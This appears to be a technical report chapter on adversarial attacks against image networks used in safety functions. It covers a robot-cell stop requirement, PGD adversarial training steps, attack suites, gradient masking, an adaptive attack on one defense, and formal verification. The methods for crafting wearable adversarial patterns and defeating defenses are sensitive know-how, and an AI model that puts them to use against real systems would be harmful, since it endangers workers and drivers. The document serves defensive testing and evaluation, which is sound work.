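Academic studies of traffic sign recognition usually count the video frames in which a network makes a mistake. A driver needs the car to display the sign when it matters, and tests on commercial cars show how much these two measures can differ.

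*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported altered signs that consistently fooled one commercial car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* tested how general such results were by reproducing three published methods for hiding signs. It prepared each attack with two publicly available networks and tested stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs on four car models from 2023 and 2024. Not every car recognised both signs, which left 30 combinations of method, network, car and sign. In each, the car passed the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

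Two of the 30 combinations worked on all three passes, both against stop-sign recognition in the same model, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers for attacks transferred to unfamiliar networks.

Three of the four models kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after the team had hidden it, so a hiding attack must succeed every time the car could detect the sign, whereas a false sign needs to succeed only once. If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, an attack that hides it 90 per cent of the time at each chance succeeds on only 35 per cent of passes (0.9¹⁰), while a false sign that works just 10 per cent of the time at each chance succeeds on 65 per cent. Successive frames are not really independent, but hiding a sign would still be harder than faking one.

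Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one model without it resisted every attack and the model that failed had it. Three failed attempts are also weak evidence about any single combination. At 95 per cent confidence, they are compatible with an attack that works up to 63 per cent of the time.

Ma and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, later tested false signs on two commercial cars. In sunshine, the cars displayed a nonexistent speed limit or children-crossing warning on 97 per cent of passes, with ten passes per scenario. The low figure for hidden signs therefore does not show that commercial systems resist attacks in general.

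In the robot cell, the dangerous attack is one that hides a person from the network. One correct image is enough to stop the arm until someone resets it, so an attacker has to fool the network in every image until it is too late to stop the arm. This gives only limited protection, because a pattern that works in one image will probably work in the next, a twentieth of a second later. The makers should therefore test with people walking through the opening and count missed stops rather than the images the network gets wrong.

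### Manipulation inside a guarded factory

An engineer might object that nobody inside a guarded factory would design a pattern to fool a camera. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) supports part of this objection. It argues that common assumptions about attackers are unreasonable for real systems and that, where they do hold, the system has a more serious security problem. An intruder who can adjust every pixel between the camera and the network could replace the feed with a recording. Real attacks also suggest that people prefer simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain cases. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

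However, the fence only keeps people away from the arm, and employees can still reach the doorway. An attacker using a printed pattern needs no other access, and the person wearing it need not have designed it. The plant's computer network may also be easier to enter than its gate. In *FH Salzburg*, a sponsored interview in Industriemagazin, the researcher Stefan Huber points out that automation systems often run for 20 or 25 years on networks designed without today's separation, while remote access and cloud connections add new ways in.

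The objection justifies moving some threats from the robustness requirement to the security requirement, but not dropping them from both. That can easily happen if the security team treats altered images as a safety problem while the safety team assumes that security keeps attackers out. Both teams should sign the same list of threats, with one owner and a review date for each. If they exclude the patterned jacket, they have to name the measure that makes it harmless. They can't exclude it just because it is unlikely, since the Machinery Regulation includes a duty to consider foreseeable malicious attempts.

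### A pass level that follows from the hazard

For ordinary use, the level comes from the SIL 2 target of one dangerous failure in a million hours. At ten entries a day, that is one in about 417,000 entries, or 2.4 per million. The makers give the network half of this allowance, 1.2 per million entries, because the camera, computer, controller and switches also need part of it.

A network can meet the limit on average and still make a deadly error every time a person in a dark coat stands in front of the dark cabinet, if that happens in only one entry in a million. The requirement therefore also needs a separate limit for each listed condition, however rare.

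Neither limit works for deliberate attacks, which have no known frequency. If 90 per cent of patterns fail to fool the network, an attacker will use one of the remaining 10 per cent. The sensible limit is zero successful patterns after a stated amount of effort by capable testers.

### The robot-cell requirement

A poorly written requirement might read, "The AI shall be robust to adversarial attacks and difficult conditions, with a robust accuracy of at least 90 per cent." Two laboratories could test the same system in good faith and reach opposite verdicts, because the requirement doesn't specify the attacks or conditions. One might add random noise to daylight photographs, while the other tests printed patterns at night.

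A good version is longer:

1. When a person enters the opening, the stop function shall bring the arm to a standstill within 300 milliseconds. The arm shall stay still until someone outside the cell resets it.
2. A missed stop is any entry after which the arm is still moving at 300 milliseconds. Unnecessary stops are not missed stops, but they shall not exceed one a day.
3. Clauses 4 to 6 apply within the operating conditions in the table above, in every combination. Outside those conditions, the function shall stop the arm.
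4. With the mix of conditions recorded at the factory, the network shall cause fewer than 1.2 missed stops per million entries.
5. In each listed condition, and in each combination of extreme values, the network shall cause no more than one missed stop per 1,000 entries.
6. No pattern that a person wears or carries, or that someone else attaches to them or projects onto them, shall cause a missed stop. Patterns may have any colours and cover a whole jacket. An independent team shall search for them for six weeks with the weights, a description of the defenses and a production cell. One missed stop that the team can repeat is a failure.
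7. If someone covers, paints or turns the camera, the function shall stop the arm.
8. The makers shall train a trial version of the network with 1 per cent of the images of people wrongly labelled "empty". This version shall still meet clause 5.
9. The security requirement covers altered video on the data link and altered weights. A separate measure at the entrance covers people whom an object hides by more than half. A named engineer shall accept responsibility for each item in writing.
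10. All tests except the trial in clause 8 shall use the camera, computer, software and weights that customers receive.

Clause 6 allows a pattern the size of a jacket because a worker can print one. A limit of 30 centimetres would make the test easier to pass without making the cell safer. The six-week limit is harder to defend, since a better team might succeed in the seventh week. If the network fails this clause, the makers can retrain it or add a second sensor that does not depend on a person's appearance. Either can satisfy the clause, because it counts missed stops.

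## Training a network to resist disturbances and testing it by attack

A network trained in the ordinary way would almost certainly fail clause 6 of the robot-cell requirement, which allows no printed pattern to cause a missed stop. RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers under attack, has included one such network for comparison. It classified 94.78 per cent of unaltered test photographs correctly, but none when an attack could change each brightness value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Developers can train a network to do much better, and testers can then attack it to measure the improvement.

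### Adversarial training step by step

In ordinary training, a program adjusts the weights w to reduce the loss L, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low score. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst image in the perturbation set instead:

minimum over w of the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in S of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training image, y is its label, S is the set of perturbations and δ is one of them. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Aleksander Madry and colleagues formulated the method this way. The maximization step attacks the current network, and the minimization step trains the network against that attack.

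Developers approximate the maximum with a search called projected gradient descent (PGD). Suppose the robot cell's makers train on an image of a worker and allow each value to change by at most ε = 8. Their program then works through this loop:

1. Start from the image with a small random change inside the limit.
2. Calculate the gradient, which gives for each of the 150,528 brightness values whether raising it would increase or reduce the loss.
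3. Move every value by α = 2 in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Move any value that is now more than 8 away from its original back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 255.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times.
6. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the resulting image, then continue with the next image.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to one line of mathematics:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

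A value that starts at 100 might rise in steps of 2 until the clipping stops it at 108.

Ten repetitions mean ten extra passes through the network for every image, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computing. A faster version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε, but the network may learn to resist that one step while remaining vulnerable to a longer search. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared single-step training with ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. At the smallest of four attack strengths, the single-step method reached 22.7 per cent robust accuracy and PGD reached 23.8 per cent. At the largest, PGD reached 4.1 per cent and the single-step method 0 per cent.

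### Training on realistic disturbances

Developers can also train on the disturbances they expect in service, such as dust, blur, sensor noise and poor light. This corruption training needs no search for the worst case. The haze formula in the robot cell's requirement takes one multiplication and one addition per value, so the makers can produce a hazy copy of every training image with very little computation. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of robots and similar systems, also describes detectors that learn to restore visibility and find objects at the same time.

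The two methods need different data. Adversarial training produces its own alterations but works best with a very large number of original images, and some developers add computer-generated ones. Corruption training works with fewer images but depends on measurements of factory conditions. For example, someone has to record the dust in the factory to know whether a 60 per cent contrast limit describes an unusually dusty day or an ordinary one.

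Neither method reliably protects a network against types of change that were absent from its training. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) attacked networks by changing only a few pixels, each by any amount, which is much more like adding a sticker than adding faint noise. One of the networks, taken from the RobustBench ranking, had been trained to withstand small changes spread over the image. Gradient-based attacks that altered 20 of the 1,024 pixels reduced its accuracy to between 6 and 14 per cent.

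The severity of a corruption matters as much as its type. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested large models on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with standard corruptions at five levels of severity. One of the best models, trained on about five billion images, failed on 6.4 per cent of images at the mildest level and 39.3 per cent at the most severe. Engineers therefore need to know how much haze the camera will face, even if the model was trained on a huge general dataset.

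The robot cell's makers should begin with corruption training, because dust and poor light occur on every shift and the operating conditions already specify how much of each to include. The makers can then add adversarial training with the printed-pattern set, so that the search in step 3 changes only the worker's clothing. Training on small changes across the whole image would be easier, since the code is freely available, but it would prepare the network for an attack that nobody at the doorway can carry out.

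### Benchmark scores and the loss of ordinary accuracy

RobustBench ranks networks by how well they withstand small changes across the whole image. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained networks in that ranking with ordinary ones. The table lists the most robust network on each set of photographs, with the best ordinary network in the last column.

| Photographs | Largest change per value | Accuracy under attack | Same network, no attack | Best ordinary network, no attack |
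|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues set all three records in *MeanSparse* (2024). They added an operation that suppresses small variations in the internal values of networks that others had trained adversarially. On CIFAR-10 this raised the score from 73.71 per cent. Some papers still treat the lower figure as the record. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, lists an earlier network by Bartoldson first. A cautious buyer would also use the lower figure until someone has tested the added operation with an attack designed for it.

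Progress has slowed. The 2018 network of Madry and colleagues scores 44.04 per cent on the CIFAR-10 test, and the leader in late 2020 scored 65.87 per cent. Bunzel found that the ranking in July 2026 contained no network newer than 2024. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that matching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the time. People reach only about 90 per cent, because the attack changes roughly a tenth of these tiny images so much that the original label no longer fits.

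The robot cell's SIL 2 target allows the network 1.2 missed stops per million entries. The best CIFAR-10 network fails on about 247,000 of every million attacked images, roughly 200,000 times that allowance. If someone attacked all ten daily entries and the network missed people at that rate, the arm would keep moving two or three times a day. SIL 2 allows the whole stop function one such failure in 114 years. The comparison is rough, since telling a person from an empty doorway is easier than sorting tiny photographs into ten classes, and attacks in a factory should be rare. But the same network also errs on 6.4 per cent of unaltered images, about 50,000 times the allowance. No plausible adjustment for these differences would bring the network within the allowance, so adversarial training alone cannot support the SIL 2 claim.

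It may even make the claim harder to support. Bunzel found that adversarially trained networks were less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published the accuracy of the identical one, though every ImageNet match was exact. Only two adversarially trained networks were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by less than half a point. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) had already reported the problem in robots. The most accurate networks were ordinary ones, and the best adversarially trained ones were clearly worse, although larger networks narrowed the gap.

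In a safety function, this loss can injure people. If adversarial training protects the robot cell from a pattern that someone wears once in ten years but doubles the rate at which the network misses workers in ordinary clothes, it makes the cell more dangerous. The makers can reduce the harm by running the attack search only on images of people. The network will then tend to err towards "person", and much of the loss should appear as unnecessary stops, which clause 2 limits to one a day.

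### Fault diagnosis in a simulated chemical plant

Process plants face the same choice with sensor readings. The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulation of a chemical production line that researchers have long used to compare fault-diagnosis methods. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024) used a version with 28 types of fault, 100 simulated runs of each and 52 readings at every moment. They trained three networks to name the fault from the readings at 32 successive moments. Without an attack, the networks were right 89 to 91 per cent of the time.

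The team then tried six attacks and six defenses. It had rescaled each sensor's readings to a standard deviation of 1, so ε = 0.30 lets an attacker change a reading by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Even at ε = 0.03, a single FGSM step cut one network's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.49, whereas random noise of the same size cut it only to 0.83.

The next table shows that network's results. The mild noise column uses ε = 0.015, which is close to normal operation, and all attacks in the other columns use ε = 0.30. C&W, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, is a slower attack that uses optimisation to search for a small change. In the last column, the attacker does not see the network's weights, but trains a copy from the network's inputs and outputs and attacks the copy.

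| Defense | Mild noise | FGSM | PGD | C&W | Attack through a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| A second network cleans the readings | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Rounding readings to 32 levels | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Penalty on steep responses in training | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
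| Defensive distillation | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| FGSM training with rounding to 256 levels | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

An attacker will choose the most damaging attack, so the lowest accuracy in each row matters most. By that standard adversarial training is far ahead, at 0.72, and its results barely change from one attack to the next. However, it also lowered accuracy without an attack from 0.90 to 0.77, so even in a plant that nobody attacks, the network would misdiagnose 23 of every 100 cases instead of 10.

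Pozdnyakov and colleagues looked for protection that would sacrifice less accuracy on normal data. Training on FGSM examples of a single strength, ε = 0.1, kept that accuracy at 0.90 but left the network unprotected at 0.05 and 0.2. Their own combined method, in the bottom row of the table, kept it at 0.89. They consider the method good protection against most attacks, and the table supports this, but PGD still cuts accuracy to 0.42, which is too low to reassure an operator. They also did not test an attack designed specifically for the combination.

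The experiment gives the attacker a lot of access, since all 52 readings can change at once. Results also depend on the network's task and on how the researchers measure success. *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* used the same simulated plant but studied detectors that only flag abnormal readings. It used extra models to check whether an altered sample was still abnormal, because otherwise the attack would have nothing to hide. Fooling one of the two detectors took changes amounting to 60 per cent of the original sample, and fooling the other took 111 per cent. An operator therefore can't apply either study's results to a different detector in a different plant without new tests.

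### Inspecting parts with four reference images

Factories often have few pictures of defects, so some inspection systems compare each part with a handful of images of good parts. A large pre-trained network converts each small patch of the picture into numbers, and the system flags a patch as a possible defect if it resembles nothing in the reference images.

Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, attacked a defect-detection system that used four reference images per product. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen defective part gets a higher defect score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. On MVTec-AD, a public collection of industrial images, the system scored 97.5 per cent. Under a PGD attack with ε = 8/255, it scored 25.8 per cent, so it usually gave the good part the higher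 defect score.

Their defense leaves the large network unchanged. It examines eight slightly shifted copies of the picture and takes the median score for each patch, while a small extra network pulls disturbed descriptions back towards normal ones. This raised the score under attack to 76.2 per cent without lowering the score on unaltered MVTec-AD images. When the two researchers attacked the defense itself, using a version of PGD that accounted for the shifts and the extra network, the score fell to 67.1 per cent.

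Khan and Krawczyk conclude that this rules out a false appearance of robustness. That is too confident after one tailored attack by the defense's own inventors, since somebody else might find a stronger one. On a second dataset, VisA, the tailored attack did slightly less damage than plain PGD (62.5 per cent under the tailored attack against 61.8 under PGD), although an attacker with more information should do at least as well.

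Other inspection work tests only ordinary disturbances. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) classifies defects on steel surfaces, checks the results on degraded images and sends a case to a person when the network's confidence is below 0.90 or its two most likely answers are close in confidence. The paper states that "robustness-aware" refers to these measures, not to a guarantee. In the robot cell nobody has time to review an uncertain image, so the arm would have to stop instead. Stopping at low confidence helps with a blurred image but not necessarily with an attack, since an adversarial example can produce a wrong answer with high confidence.

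### Fixed attack suites

Defenders who choose their own attacks can easily choose weak ones, even in good faith. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein addressed this with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings to adjust. Two are versions of PGD that adapt their own step size and maximise different measures of error. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random squares in the image and uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended networks, the scores were often more than ten points below the published ones. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the current standard tool.

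Results are comparable only if everyone runs the full suite. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* left out one of the four attacks and used a quarter of the test images, and it reports that its accuracies are about half a point above those in the official ranking. This difference is harmless when a paper discloses it, but it is large enough to change the order near the top of the ranking.

A suite also finds only the failures that its methods can reach. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared two strong attacks that alter a few pixels. One broke 455 cases that the other missed, but missed 263 that the other broke. On a network trained against such changes, accuracy was 75 per cent under one attack and 32 per cent under another that altered the same number of pixels, so testing with only the first would have overstated the network's robustness.

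AutoAttack is a quick first test for the robot cell's network. If the network fails, the makers know within a day that something is wrong. A pass is little evidence of how the network handles jackets, because AutoAttack alters pixels all over the image and does not model clothing.

### How a defense hides its gradients

PGD uses the gradient to choose which way to move. If a defense makes the gradient useless, PGD fails to find harmful images that still exist, and the network looks robust. Researchers call this gradient masking. *REGroup* (2020) distinguishes three causes: the gradient can shrink almost to zero, be missing because a step in the calculation has none, or become noisy because the defense adds randomness.

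Suppose the robot cell's makers round each brightness value down to a multiple of 16 before the network receives it. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. PGD stops where it started and finds no failures. But an attacker who may change the value by 8 can lower it from 100 to 92, which becomes 80, so the rounding doubles the change from 8 to 16. To find such changes, the attacker only has to calculate the gradient as if the rounding weren't there.

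Defensive distillation showed the same masking effect in the plant benchmark. In this method, developers train a second network on the softened outputs of the first, which flattens the gradients. The second network scored 0.81 under PGD, which made it look better than adversarial training, but only 0.23 under C&W. The attack through a copy also succeeded, because the copy had normal gradients. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found masking even without an obvious trick like rounding, in a network whose every operation had a usable gradient.

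Many published defenses have failed under later analysis. At a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, seven of nine papers on defenses relied on gradient masking, according to *MUTEN* (2021). Later studies broke nine or thirteen defenses at a time. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that were later shown to fail. RobustBench's ranking from late 2020 includes four proposed defenses with ordinary accuracies of 89 to 94 per cent but robust accuracies of 0 to 1.35 per cent.

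### An adaptive attack on one defense

Attacks that break these defenses are usually adaptive, meaning that someone designed them around the particular defense. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) describes one in unusual detail. The defense makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds random noise and combines the answers of many internal layers with a special voting rule. It had strong evidence in its favour. It kept 61.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and when its inventors let an attack run without limits, the resulting pictures resembled the target class, which is typical of robust networks.

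Zhang and colleagues first plotted how the loss changed around an image and found spikes where a gradient search would get stuck. They also tested the original attack by retraining the network's last layer to guarantee that every image had an adversarial example nearby. The attack found such an example in only 60 per cent of cases, so it was too weak to support any claim of robustness.

They then removed the obstacles one at a time:

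| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, prepared on a copy that averages the layers instead of voting | 32.6% |
| Gradient averaged over many random draws | 27.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% |

None of these techniques was new. The team used only 100 test images, which is plenty to refute a claim of 62 per cent but far too few to establish one.

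One of the defense's inventors found that the first version of the attack also had a programming error, which allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. The corrected attack saves its final images to disk, and a separate program compares each one with the original image and tests it against the defense. Every laboratory should check its attacks this way, because a manufacturer will rightly reject a failure if the attack that caused it broke the agreed rules.

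Adaptive attacks take skilled people a lot of time, which is the main argument for fixed attack suites, but AI may reduce that time. Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents the papers and code of published defenses and asked them to write working attacks. In March 2025 the best agent succeeded against 21 per cent of 51 real implementations. Those models are now old, so a manufacturer should expect both its testers and its attackers to have much more capable agents.

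### DARPA's GARD program

The US military research agency DARPA tried to end the cycle in which defenses were proposed and then broken. In presenting its program Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), DARPA (2019) said that existing defenses protected only against specific attacks defined in advance. GARD was to develop a theory of why networks are vulnerable, build defenses against broad categories of attack and test them in realistic scenarios.

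DARPA's *GARD*, the program's web page, lists four public results:

- Armory, a platform for running repeatable tests of defenses
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library of attacks and defenses
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying printed patches that fool object detectors
- a self-study course from Google Research, with simple defenses to practise on

ART began outside GARD, which then paid for its further development, according to DARPA (2021). AutoAdvExBench later used the practice defenses as its easy part. One agent broke 75 per cent of them but only 13 per cent of the real defenses, so a tester who has finished the course still has a lot to learn about breaking real ones.

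DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that some tools went to the Pentagon's AI office as the GARD program wound down. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for the program in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025. Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical attacks. He may be right, but the public results are mainly testing tools, and none is the general defense implied by the program's name. The testing tools are probably more useful to a manufacturer. The robot cell's makers can use ART to run standard attacks in their first week and Armory to repeat them after every retraining.

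### Physical trials

An attack on stored images doesn't test the effects of printing, folds in the cloth, the lens or the camera's automatic exposure. Any of these can ruin a pattern that works on a computer, and the low success rates of copied attacks on commercial traffic-sign recognition show how much less effective an attack can become. But a team can design a pattern to survive these conditions by averaging the gradient over many simulated distances, angles and folds, and looking for a pattern that works in most of them. The same kind of averaging defeated the random noise in the ensemble defense.

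In the doorway trials, the robot cell's testers should use people of different heights. On every pass, they should record the distance, the light and the time at which the arm stopped. If a pattern fools the network on the computer but not in the doorway, the testers should find out why. The reason may be a real limit on the attack, such as colours that no printer can produce, or it may be a cheap printer, in which case the next attacker could use a better one.

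### Signs of a weak evaluation

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. Evaluators should adapt attacks to the defense, use several different kinds and check that each search has run long enough to finish. An assessor can spot many problems from the test report alone:

- The testers used only random noise or single-step attacks.
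- A sophisticated attack does less damage than a simple one. In the plant benchmark, the network with rounded readings kept 0.71 accuracy under C&W but 0.29 under FGSM, which suggests that C&W got stuck.
- Accuracy hardly falls as the attacker's limit grows. In the same benchmark, distillation kept another of the three networks at 0.88 to 0.89 under PGD while ε rose twentyfold.
- Some accuracy remains when the attacker may change every pixel completely. It should be zero, because the attacker could simply replace the image. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read voting papers, one attack still left 16 per cent, and the researchers inferred that the network was masking its gradients.
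- All the attacks are close relatives of PGD. They tend to fail for the same reason, so five of them are little better than one.
- Nobody attacked the complete system. The testers switched off a filter or a second network to make the calculation easier, or never tried to get around it.
- The report gives no evidence that the attack works on anything. It should break an undefended version of the same network.
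- The report omits the size of the allowed changes, the number of steps or the accuracy on unaltered images.

An evaluation can pass all these checks and still be poor, because the checks reveal only known mistakes. An attack that nobody has tried could break the defense.

### What a passed test entitles the makers to claim

A single repeatable missed stop would fail clause 6, but an unsuccessful search supports only a limited claim. Suppose an independent team spends six weeks on the cell with full knowledge of the network, prints 60 patterns and records 3,000 walks without a missed stop. The makers may then write:

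"Between 1 March and 12 April, four testers who had the network's weights and a description of its defenses searched for patterns on clothing that cause a missed stop in version 2.3. They used the attacks listed in the appendix, including two designed for this network, and found no such pattern. The same methods caused missed stops in an earlier, undefended version."

The makers cannot claim that the cell is robust against adversarial patterns, or that fewer than one pattern in a thousand would succeed. The team chose its patterns by searching, so they are not a random sample. The makers also cannot use the result as a failure rate in their SIL 2 calculation.

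The result is still useful evidence, because an attacker with less knowledge, less time and the same methods would probably fail too. The assessor can judge whether that describes the people who can reach the doorway. The remaining uncertainty has to be handled outside the network. In its seminar handout *Robustness assessment of deep neural networks*, the German occupational-safety institute IFA recommends robustness methods for developing and validating a network, but holds that only the design of the whole system, for example with additional sensors, can reduce the uncertainty that is left.

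## Proving robustness mathematically

Six weeks without a successful attack on the robot cell do not show that a later attack would fail. A mathematical proof can rule out successful attacks within a stated perturbation set, because it covers every input in the set, including those no tester thought of. Engineers have three main ways to obtain such a proof. They can calculate how far the network's scores can move (bound propagation, often combined with an exact search), classify many noisy copies of the input and use the most common result (randomized smoothing), or build the network to limit how much it amplifies changes in the input (Lipschitz bounds).

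### A proof by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, which calculates:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.8)

score = h₁ + h₂ − 0.1

A positive score means "safe". Here h₁ and h₂ are both 0.2, so the score is 0.3. Suppose each input may move by up to 0.1. The engineer wants to know whether the score stays positive for every combination of these changes.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), tracks the lowest and highest possible values at each step through the network. Here x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The lowest value of x₁ − x₂ is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the lowest value of x₁ + x₂ − 0.8 is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.8 = 0. With h₁ and h₂ both at 0, the lowest score is −0.1. This result is inconclusive because the network may be unsafe or the calculation may be too crude.

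Here it is too crude. h₁ reaches 0 only when x₂ is 0.5, and h₂ reaches 0 only when x₂ is 0.3, and x₂ cannot have both values at once. Linear bound propagation avoids the mistake by carrying formulas instead of single numbers. Since max(0, z) is never smaller than z,

score ≥ (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 0.8) − 0.1 = 2x₁ − 0.9.

The two x₂ terms cancel and x₁ is at least 0.5, so the score is at least +0.1 and the network is safe. The inputs (0.5, 0.4) produce exactly this score, so +0.1 is the true minimum. If each input may move by d instead of 0.1, the same formula gives a lowest score of 0.3 − 2d, which is positive for d below 0.15. At d = 0.2, the inputs (0.4, 0.4) give a score of −0.1, which is a real failure.

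In a large network, even good linear bounds leave some slack. A complete verifier, which always reaches an answer given enough time, removes the slack by dividing the problem into parts and bounding each one separately, a method called branch and bound. In the example, this allows even the crude interval method to complete the proof. With the range of x₂ cut in half, the lower bound on the score is exactly 0 in each half, which is not quite enough. With the range cut into quarters, the bound is +0.05 in each, which completes the proof.

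Splitting each of five inputs into four parts produces 1,024 combinations, but doing the same for the robot cell's 150,528 brightness values produces a number of combinations with more than 90,000 digits. On images, verifiers therefore usually split the max operations instead. Each operation either passes its value on or replaces it with zero, and once the verifier has fixed all these choices, the rest of the network is a linear formula. A network with 300 such operations still has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. As Brau and colleagues recount, Guy Katz's team proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids explosive growth in the worst case. Good bounds help because they eliminate most combinations before the verifier has to examine them.

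### Collision avoidance with five inputs

The networks that made this field practical belong to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the system has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five inputs describing the state of the aircraft and produces five outputs, one for each possible turn instruction. The system issues the instruction with the lowest output.

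Because the network has only five inputs, splitting their ranges into smaller regions is practical. The inputs also have physical meanings, so engineers can write safety rules directly in terms of them. A rule such as "if another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, do not advise flying on" becomes a range for each input and a condition on the outputs. The rule applies to every encounter within those ranges and needs no test images or labels.

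In 2017, Katz and colleagues published ten properties of this kind. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Researchers now use 186 combinations of network and property as a standard test. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved that the property held in 139 and found a violation in the other 47. Each violation comes with a specific encounter that an engineer can replay in a simulator.

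A proof of this kind holds regardless of an attacker's skill or the choice of test cases, but its value depends on the ten properties being the right ones and on the aircraft's sensors correctly measuring the other aircraft's position.

### What current verifiers can prove

The verification competition VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. Its organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost and stop each task at a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time carries no penalty.

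The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, first attacks the network and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It decided 1,551 tasks, so a company without specialists could expect to handle some useful cases.

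The table gives the best result by a single tool on five groups of tasks. Where the organisers did not state a limit per task, it shows the average.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time per task | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 139 proved, 47 violated |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part (Collins Aerospace) | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | about 6 minutes | 45 proved, 17 violated |
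| Small photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 127 proved, 33 violated, 40 undecided |
| Traffic signs, with weights of only +1 or −1 in most layers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 480 seconds | 0 proved, 36 violated, 9 undecided |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | about 20 minutes | 18 proved |

The last row is surprising because VGG-16 is by far the largest network and takes images of the same size as the robot cell's. It had only 18 tasks, which ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all of them. Network size alone does not prevent a proof if the perturbation set is small enough. The traffic-sign networks are much smaller, but their tasks allowed changes of 1 to 15 brightness steps in every value, and no tool proved any of them.

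These shares measure how well the tools perform and give little indication of how robust the networks are. For CIFAR-100, the organisers' source had removed every image that a simple method could already verify. The Collins tasks are more informative for industry. The network uses a series of sensor readings to estimate how long a part will last, and some properties require the estimate to move consistently in one direction as the readings shift. Seven tools decided all 62 tasks, which suggests that networks for plant sensors are easier to verify than those for cameras.

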